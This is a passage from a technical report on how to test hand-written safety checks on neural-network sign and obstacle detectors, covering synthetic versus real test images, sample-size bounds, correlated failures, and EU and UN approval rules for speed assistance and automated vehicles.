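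The railway simulation, in which the check made the locomotive less safe, drew its images at random and so could not capture this repetition. A better version would choose one recorded approach for each run and show its images in order as the train advances. Gruteser and colleagues explain that a plain video isn't enough because the train in it can't brake and its signals can't change. They had some success with a commercial train simulator, but it fitted badly with the separate steps of their mathematical model. Their program also placed every reported signal at the same distance ahead, because the detector gave no distance. A test of late or repeated refusals would need each signal's actual distance.

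### Real, simulated and generated images

Fog at noon at site B may not occur for months, so it is very tempting to generate images of it. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues propose using synthetic images to fill such gaps in driving data. It is hard to know whether the check's error rate on those images resembles its rate on the track.

Some of the closest evidence comes from *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025), which presents 105,500 synthetic images of 211 German road signs, made with a trained network for dirt and wear and a physical simulation for light. A classifier trained only on these images was right on 98.3% of real photographs, so they are good training material. They are much less reliable as a test, because a classifier trained on real photographs scored 99.9% on other photographs from the same collection, but 89.4% on the new synthetic images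 and 77.1% on an older synthetic set. Changing the rendering software was enough to move the 89.4% score to 87.4%.

The result on real photographs probably overstates the classifier's performance, since the training and test photographs came from the same collection. But nobody could have worked out the classifier's error rate on German roads from the two synthetic results, which differ by a factor of two. Sielemann and colleagues say test data must meet considerably higher demands than training data.

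Synthetic images also vary only in the ways their makers thought of. In this collection the camera's tilt has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, so images made this way would practically never test the railway check's limit of 18 degrees, which is nine standard deviations out. The simulation also leaves out the reflective coating that makes road signs shine in headlamps, so it is a poor guide to night conditions. When signs are pasted into images, as in the Düsseldorf tests, the cut edge can give a sign a sharper outline than it would have in haze, and the check depends on outlines.

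Newer systems generate whole driving scenes that respond to the vehicle's actions. These could supply the closed-loop stage, but they can produce impossible events, such as a sign whose stripe slowly rotates as the train approaches. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for measuring the coverage of such tests, therefore records whether each outcome is admissible as evidence.

Tests on generated and recorded scenes can also lead to different conclusions about transfer. Poh and colleagues discuss an earlier study that removed Pittsburgh from a model's training data and found no drop in its score on a benchmark that includes re-rendered scenes. When they repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with two other models, both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. The choice of models may explain part of the difference, and Poh and colleagues leave open whether their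 result would hold for re-rendered scenes.

No published study appears to compare a hand-written sign check's error rates on a real stretch of track and in a simulation of it. The team could do this itself by generating images that match the signs, light and angles of the sessions it has photographed, then running the check on both sets. If the check rejects 6% of detections in the photographs and 5% in the simulated images at noon, simulated images may reasonably fill a gap in the daytime plan. If those rates are 28% and 8% at night, the team needs to photograph the signs at night.

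## How many tests are enough, and how independent must they be?

A plan like the one with 16 photo sessions specifies which conditions to test, but not how many images to use for each. If a check refuses all of 100 false detections, its false acceptance rate could still be 1% or higher, because a check that accepts exactly 1% of false detections has a 37% chance of refusing all 100.

### The rule of three

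If a check accepts a share p of false detections and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a false acceptance is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that the false acceptance rate is below 1%, a team needs about 300 false detections (exactly 299), all refused. To show that the false rejection rate is below 5%, it needs about 60 correct detections (exactly 59), all accepted. If the true rate were above the bound, a test with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The round figures come from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the bound to estimate the number of tests needed.

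Requiring zero failures fails many good checks. A check that rejects 2% of correct detections is well within a 5% limit, but it has only a 30% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure. A test that allows up to four failures in 181 trials gives the same assurance, and this check would have a 70% chance of passing it.

Testing many conditions also increases the number of images needed for each one. If a team calculates a 95% bound for each of 16 sessions, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 56%. To keep that chance to 5%, the team has to replace 3/n with about 5.8/n, which nearly doubles the number of images needed to get the same bound.

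### One false acceptance in 17,440

With one failure, the formula gains a second term for the n places where the failure could have occurred:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.74/n

In the 2025 railway test, the check accepted 1 of the smallest detector's 17,440 false detections. If the trials were independent, the upper bound on the rate at which it accepts false detections is 4.74/17,440, or about 0.027%.

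They were not, because Roßbach and Leuschel made all the signs from what they call "a small number of base images". If the check handles one copy of a picture correctly, it will probably handle many of the others correctly too, so each extra copy adds little information. The standard correction for such clusters is

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of copies per picture and ρ is the correlation between copies. For rare failures, a correlation of 0.1 means that if the check fails on one copy, it has about a 10% chance of failing on any other copy of that picture.

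Suppose the 17,440 false detections came from 20 base images, 872 from each. The 20 is only illustrative, because the paper doesn't give the real number. With a correlation of 0.1 within each image, the effective number of trials is 17,440/88.1, or about 198. One failure in 198 trials gives a bound of 2.4%, almost 90 times the first figure. A more lenient method, which also scales down the number of failures, still gives a bound of about 1.5%.

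| Correlation between copies | Effective trials | Upper bound on false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,440 | 0.027% |
| 0.01 | 1,796 | 0.26% |
| 0.1 | 198 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 11% |

Making more copies of each picture would hardly help. With 20 pictures and a correlation of 0.1 between copies of the same picture, the effective number of trials cannot exceed 20/0.1 = 200, so doubling the number of copies would add only about one effective trial. Using 40 pictures with half as many copies of each would raise the effective number to 392.

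Nobody can estimate the correlation from a single false acceptance. The real clusters are also less clear-cut than in this example, because some false detections probably came from the background instead of a pasted sign, and neighbouring video frames show nearly the same background. Publishing the number of base images and the results for each would allow a much better estimate.

Real photographs form clusters too. If a camera takes ten frames of each sign and the correlation between frames of the same sign is 0.5, a team that needs the equivalent of 299 independent trials has to collect about 1,645 frames from 165 signs. With 100 frames per sign, it would still need 151 signs.

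### When the detector and the check fail together

A false detection gets through only if the detector makes a mistake and the check accepts it. It is tempting to multiply the two average rates, but that works only if the failures are independent. Here is an invented example:

| | Share of cases | Detector errs | Check accepts an error | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
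| Night | 10% | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Average | | 2.9% | 0.59% | 0.10% |

Multiplying the averages gives 2.9% × 0.59% = 0.017%. The true rate is 0.10%, about six times higher, because darkness makes both programs worse at the same time, even though they fail independently within each row. Night accounts for 99% of the accepted errors.

The 0.59% is misleading because it weights the check's performance by time, while most of the detector's errors happen at night. Weighted by the number of errors, the check accepts 3.5% of them, and 2.9% × 3.5% gives the correct 0.10%. A team can avoid this mistake by measuring the check on the detector's errors, in the proportions that occur in service.

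Different authors don't guarantee independent failures either. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a missile defence program from the same specification, without working together. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs. On 1,255 inputs, more than one version failed, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Some inputs were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones.

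In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that neural networks with quite different designs also tended to misclassify the same images, far more often than their accuracy alone would explain. The overlap between the errors of networks and people was only slightly above chance. A hand-written check may therefore share fewer failures with a detector than a second network would, but this does not help if fog hides the sign from both the check and the detector.

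### Six channels and one fog bank

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) uses this multiplication to argue that a driverless freight train could be safe enough. It proposes three modules, each with one camera channel that uses a neural network and one that uses conventional image processing. The train brakes if any channel reports an obstacle, so a collision requires all six channels to miss it.

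They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that an obstacle or a badly degraded view occurs twice a day. With independent failures, the hazard rate is

(2/24) × 0.04⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

which is almost 300 times better than their limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

A small shared weakness would undo this result. For example, 1% of these encounters might happen in thin fog, where each channel misses half the obstacles. Each channel would still miss 4% overall if it did slightly better than before in clear air. All six would then miss the obstacle in at least 0.01 × 0.5⁶, or about 0.016%, of encounters. The hazard rate would rise to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 130 times the limit, although testing each channel by itself would still find a 4% miss rate.

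Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that fog, snow and sandstorms can affect both channels, but they expect at least one camera to detect such conditions, for example because successive images show no clear shapes, and the train to stop. That seems plausible for dense fog but less so for thin fog, which leaves shapes visible. The Tesla crashes in poor visibility also show that a system can fail to detect that its cameras are impaired.

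For the remaining failures, they propose a statistical test of whether the two channels rely on different pixels. If the test finds no dependence, they treat the failures as independent and multiply the two failure rates. This step is weak because channels that rely on different pixels can still fail together. At dusk, one channel might look at an obstacle's outline and the other at its texture, and both could miss it because the whole image is too dark. Counting how often both channels miss the same obstacle would be more direct, although failures that rare require a very large test.

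### Sampling what the network treats as different

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, ask how many images it takes to measure a channel's error rate in the first place. They want to estimate a rate of about 4% to within 0.1 percentage points on the unsafe side, with 99.9% confidence. With independent images, the margin of error is

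e ≈ 1/(2n) + 3.09 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / n)

and a margin of 0.001 requires 367,702 images. This is far more than the rule of three would suggest, because estimating a 4% rate precisely takes much more data than showing that a rate is below some limit.

They call the independence of the images "the crucial problem". A person might pick a car, a cow and a fallen tree as three different tests, but the network may process two of them in nearly the same way. They therefore sort images by how the network treats them. Two images belong to the same class if one can gradually turn into the other without the network's answer changing along the way. Testers then draw random images in batches, each large enough to contain every known class at least once.

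The batch size follows from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of cards. In the worked example, the network has 330 classes of error, each covering about 0.012% of images. It takes 52,617 images on average to see every class. The example uses batches of 90,000 to be safe, so five batches contain 450,000 images. For an average miss rate of 2%, the upper bound is then about 2.1%.

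The method also allows for undiscovered classes and counts them all as missed obstacles. If no new class appears in 450,000 independent images, the rule of three limits any single undiscovered class to about 0.0007% of images.

However, this limit applies only to the mix of images in the test, and a class that almost never occurs in summer may be common in January. The method assumes that testers draw images at random from the conditions the train will meet and have listed the types of obstacle in advance. The figures in the example are also fictitious, because there was no public collection of railway obstacles. Peleska and colleagues tried the sorting method only on small pictures of handwritten digits, with 0, 1 and 2 standing in for obstacles, and found five classes.

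For a conventional program, Gleirscher and colleagues suggest putting images in the same class if they follow the same path through the code. This would help testers exercise every part of the railway sign check, but it wouldn't reveal false acceptances. A real stop sign and two parallel planks can follow the same path, since the check accepts both for the same reason.

### Taking a guarantee to a new place

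Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, address the case where the conditions do change. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect data in the original environment and calculate a range for how often the perception system makes each kind of error in each situation.
2. Use a program called a model checker to find the lowest probability that the vehicle stays safe, whatever the true error rates within those ranges.
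3. Collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that its error rates also lie within the ranges.

The result is a nested guarantee. For example, the new place is 90% likely to fit the old ranges, and if it does, the vehicle is at least 95% likely to complete its task safely.

For the railway check, step 1 might give a false rejection rate between 4% and 8%, and step 2 might show that the train is safe enough anywhere in that range. Suppose the check then rejects 6 of 100 signs at a new yard. If all rates were considered equally likely beforehand, the probability that the yard's true rate lies in the range is only about 60%. With 60 rejections in 1,000, the probability rises to about 99%. A yard with a rate of 2% would count as a poor fit even though the check works better there.

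Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that moves towards a target whose position it can only estimate. The model checker guaranteed a success probability of at least 58%, and the agent succeeded in every test run in the original environment. In four new samples from that environment, the probability of a fit was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments where they shifted the position estimates, the probability was zero.

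The separation is clear, but the shifts were large enough to reduce the agent's success rate to between 2.5% and 50.5%. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they couldn't be certain whether those environments still fitted. A slightly darker yard would probably be one of these harder cases. Their theorem covers the most cautious version of the method, which uses the situation with the worst fit. The experiments report the median instead, so up to half of the situations could fit less well than the reported figure.

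The guarantee doesn't extend to an environment nobody has visited, because it requires independent runs from that environment. It also assumes that conditions there will stay as they were when the team collected those runs.

### Counting yards instead of images

If the claim is that a check works in new yards, each yard counts as one trial, no matter how many photographs are taken there. If the check passes in four randomly chosen yards, the 95% upper bound on the share of yards where it would fail is 53%. Showing with the same confidence that it would fail in fewer than 5% of yards takes 59 randomly chosen yards without a failure. Few railways could afford to test a single check in that many yards, and the result still wouldn't cover a sign design introduced the following year.

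For conditions outside the sample, the team has to reason from how the check works. No number of summer photographs can bound the error rate in snow. But the team can tell from the steps of the railway check that snow stuck to the black stripe will cause false rejections, and can prepare for them before the first winter.

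## What do approval rules require of such checks?

No law appears to set a pass mark for a hand-written check on a neural network. The closest rule is the European Union's approval test for intelligent speed assistance, a system that works out the speed limit, usually with a camera and a map, and warns the driver or slows the car. New cars in the EU have had to include this system since July 2024. The test applies to the whole system, whether or not it contains such a check, but it must account for transfer because a car approved in one member state must read the signs in all the others.

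### The EU test for reading speed limits

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (European Commission, 2021) contains the test. A 2023 amendment only corrected some language versions, according to the EEA Joint Committee (2025).

The *Catalogue of road signs*, an annex to the law, lists the speed limit signs of each member state. Its notes say that signs at town boundaries may vary in shape and size, so a check can't assume a single outline. The notes also require electronic signs to refresh at least 1,000 times a second so that cameras capture them correctly.

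Approval of the sign-reading function has three parts:

- **Signs with a number.** The testers choose at least three, including an electronic one, and place them where the car's map doesn't show them. The car must display the right limit within two seconds of passing each sign.
- **Signs without a number, or with the number struck through.** The testers choose at least three of these, such as a town sign, and the same two-second limit applies.
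- **A 400 km drive on public roads.** Urban roads, other ordinary roads and motorways must each make up at least 25% of the distance, and at least 15% of it must be in darkness. The car must have the right limit for 90% of the total distance and 80% of the distance on each type of road.

The manufacturer can use documents to demonstrate compliance for every other sign in the catalogue. Documents are also enough for other countries. Nobody has to drive there, but the manufacturer has to identify difficult situations in those countries and explain how the system copes with them.

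The system must work by day and by night, but it doesn't have to work in blinding sunlight, or in fog, heavy rain or snow that makes signs harder to see. It only has to work for signs that are undamaged, uncovered and in clear view of the camera for at least one second.

### How good a test of transfer it is

The best feature is that the testers place the numbered signs themselves, so a car can't pass by remembering where they are. But there are only three signs, and even if they were a random sample and the car read all of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 63%.

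The road test is broader, but the manufacturer helps to choose the route, and an average over distance can hide poor performance in one condition. Suppose the car drives the minimum 60 of the 400 km in the dark. It could show the wrong limit for 40 of those 60 km, be right everywhere else, and still pass with exactly 90%, as long as the errors were spread over the three types of road.

The test does not cover weather or wear. The law also requires a warning light when something blocks the camera, except for temporary causes such as sun glare. Sun glare was one of the conditions in the Tesla investigation.

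The law has stronger requirements for changes that happen after the car is sold. For at least 14 years after building the car, the manufacturer must keep the system as reliable as the road test requires. It must also supply updates when the sign catalogue changes. When a new sign design is introduced, this duty probably helps more than any test before approval.

### Fitted systems on real roads

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, drove three cars on British roads and scored each by distance and by how it handled every change of speed limit. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports the results, and Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* names the best and worst cars.

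| Car | Right limit, by distance | Right limit, by change |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

The MG would just pass the EU's distance test, yet it got about one change in four wrong. The two scores differ because an error in a short zone affects little of the total distance. A car that ignores the speed limit through 500 metres of roadworks is wrong for about 0.1% of a 400 km test, although people may be working along those 500 metres. Neither article gives the number of changes, and Britain is outside the area where the EU law applies, so the figures are only a rough guide to performance in the EU.

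All three cars also displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, such as 5, 15 and 100 mph. Thatcham's engineer Yousif Al-Ani wants systems to filter out such readings. That filter would be a simple hand-specified check against a list of each country's legal limits. Like the runway rule on the aircraft's position, it would not use the image, so fog would not affect it, but it would accept a reading of 60 from a sign that showed 50. The check would also have to be set for the right country, since 100 is a valid limit in km/h.

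Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, has a more demanding road test in its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), but manufacturers don't need a good rating to sell a car.

| | EU approval test | Euro NCAP test |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 400 km, or over 300 km if the score is stable | At least 2,000 km |
| Countries | One is enough | Three to five |
| Driving at night | At least 15% | At least 10% |
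| Who sets the route | Testers, authority and manufacturer | Euro NCAP |
| What counts | Distance | Distance and individual events |

An event can be a change in either the real speed limit or the displayed one, so the score includes false detections. Even so, Euro NCAP says in its protocol for trucks that the speed assistance test is "not intended to provide statistically significant evidence" of how well systems work.

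The EU is due to review its vehicle safety law in 2027. In *The Automotive Omnibus proposal and the new vehicle subcategory* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, lists more accurate speed assistance among its priorities.

### Laws for vehicles without a driver

The speed assistance law can leave out fog because the driver remains responsible for obeying the limit. If a vehicle has no driver, somebody has to show that it either copes with fog or stops.

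*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. Its definition of operational safety covers hazards from false and missed detections, and from fog, rain, shadows and sunlight. Its critical scenarios include heavy rain and low sun that dazzles the cameras. The manufacturer must also describe how the design keeps the vehicle safe outside its operational design domain.

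Under the law, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than in a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations within the vehicle's operational design domain. This standard applies to the whole vehicle, so a check with a high false rejection rate could still be acceptable if the vehicle responds to rejections safely.

The approval rules matter more now that more vehicles can be approved under them. Approval used to cover at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds tests for automated valet parking so that vehicles with this feature can be approved in unlimited numbers.

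A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which serve countries with different approval systems. The United Nations (2026) issued a formal notice of the Regulation on 30 July. Countries normally have six months to object, so the Regulation should not take effect before the end of January 2027.

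The UN rules require virtual, track and road testing, a safety case and monitoring after the vehicles go on sale, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulations. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The co-chair of the drafting group told a UN meeting in March that the rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass marks, GlobalAutoRegs reports. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, from the testing-software company Foretellix, says manufacturers need a documented method for finding scenarios and must show how well their tests cover the domain. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also lists a guidance document on the necessary evidence, which was before the UN forum in November 2026.

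A manufacturer that relies on a hand-written check would therefore have to argue that the check works throughout the domain. The amount of evidence needed will depend largely on the authority reviewing the argument.

### Voluntary standards for cars and other products

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera misreading a sign in low sun. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Snow that joins the two halves of a railway sign, for example, would be an unknown hazardous scenario until somebody identified it. Engineers try to find such scenarios, for example through long road trials, and must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard leaves the numerical targets to the manufacturer.

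ISO/PAS 8800 followed in December 2024 and applies this approach to AI in road vehicles, including the data used to develop it, monitors and supervision in service. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO must review after three years.

UL 4600, whose third edition dates from 2023, covers autonomous products in general and is built around a safety case. It requires the company to define measurements that would reveal if a claim in the safety case stopped being true, which suits runtime checks particularly well. For the railway sign check, the claim might be that it refuses fewer than 5% of correct stop sign reports. The railway could then count how often a train passes a mapped stop sign without an accepted report. The count would also include signs the detector missed, but a sudden rise would show that something had changed.

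### Aviation and rail

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its non-binding machine learning guidance in March 2024 and proposed more formal specifications in November 2025. Dario and colleagues quote the guidance's definition of the operational design domain, which covers the conditions that an individual AI component, rather than the whole aircraft, is designed for. The distinction matters because an aircraft can be on a normal approach in permitted weather while its camera produces an image unlike anything in the training data. Dario and colleagues therefore treat monitoring operating conditions and monitoring for unfamiliar images as separate tasks, and cite EASA in support of both.

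Rail has the strictest numerical targets. The EU's regulation on railway risk assessment sets a design target of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour for a function whose failure could kill many people, and 10⁻⁷ if the accident would typically affect only a few people but kill at least one. Suppose a locomotive meets ten stop signs an hour and its detector labels one in 1,000 of them "track free". If every such label that gets past the sign check counts as a failure, the check can accept at most one in 100,000 of these labels to meet the 10⁻⁷ target. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 300,000 independent mislabelled signs, and the check would have to refuse all of them. The 2025 test had 30,619 false detections of all kinds, made from a few pictures.

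In practice, railway engineers following the standard EN 50129 (2018) calculate rates for random hardware failures and control design mistakes through strict development procedures, rather than testing software this way. Those procedures can prevent a mistyped tolerance, but they help less when a specification is so loose that two pale planks also meet it.

The 2011 rail software standard, EN 50128, already listed an independent runtime monitor, called a "safety bag", that stops the main computer from doing anything unsafe. EN 50716 replaced that standard in 2023.

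### Is evidence from unseen conditions compulsory?

None of these laws or standards appears to require testing a check in conditions that its developers never saw. EASA's guidance comes close, because it says developers should keep test data separate from training data. But that separation protects against a network memorising its training examples, and a hand-written check has no training data. An engineer could look through the test images, adjust the tilt limit to suit them and still comply.

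A company could voluntarily include the results of a held-out test in its safety case, and an assessor could ask for them. A railway that buys a check could also make the test a condition of the contract.

### Moving a safety argument to a new setting

Suppose a railway has approved the sign check for one yard and wants to use it in another. Researchers at the University of York have proposed a process called transfer assurance for this kind of move. It is research, and no regulator appears to require it. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, summarise its three stages:

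1. The team develops the network and its safety case. It also builds monitors that detect changes which would invalidate the safety case, and justifies its choice of monitors.
2. When something changes, the team assesses the impact and decides what to update.
3. The team retrains the network, redoes the affected parts of the safety case, recreates the monitors and updates their justification.

Vardal and colleagues built a learned monitor for the first stage. They added haze and blur to pictures of German road signs at many strengths and in every combination, then measured a sign classifier's accuracy on each set. They labelled sets with over 70% accuracy as safe for normal driving, those between 40% and 70% as requiring a lower speed, and those below 40% as requiring the car to stop or hand over control. A second network learned to predict the label from an image. The thresholds are only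 examples, and 70% would be a lenient standard for normal driving.

This monitor's labels come from the classifier's accuracy. If the team retrains the classifier, the labels may be wrong and the monitor has to be rebuilt. A hand-written check needs different work. Vardal and colleagues don't discuss such checks, so the right-hand column below is inferred from how the railway check works.

| Change | Learned monitor | Railway sign check |
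|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Relabel the images and rebuild | Keep the code, but measure both error rates again |
| New camera | Retest, and rebuild if image quality differs | Review the brightness threshold and retest |
| Yard with leaning posts | Measure the detector again and relabel if needed | Justify the tilt limit again or change it |
| New sign design | Retrain the detector, then rebuild | Write a new specification |

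The first row is easy to overlook because the check itself has not changed. In the 2025 railway test, however, the same code rejected 18.9% of one detector's correct reports and 9.1% of another's.

The process also needs a trigger for the second stage. A monitor trained on haze and blur will probably react to fog, but it may not react to a new sign photographed in clear air, because that image is neither hazy nor blurred. The railway would need its own list of changes that trigger a review, such as a new sign, camera or detector, instead of waiting for an alarm.
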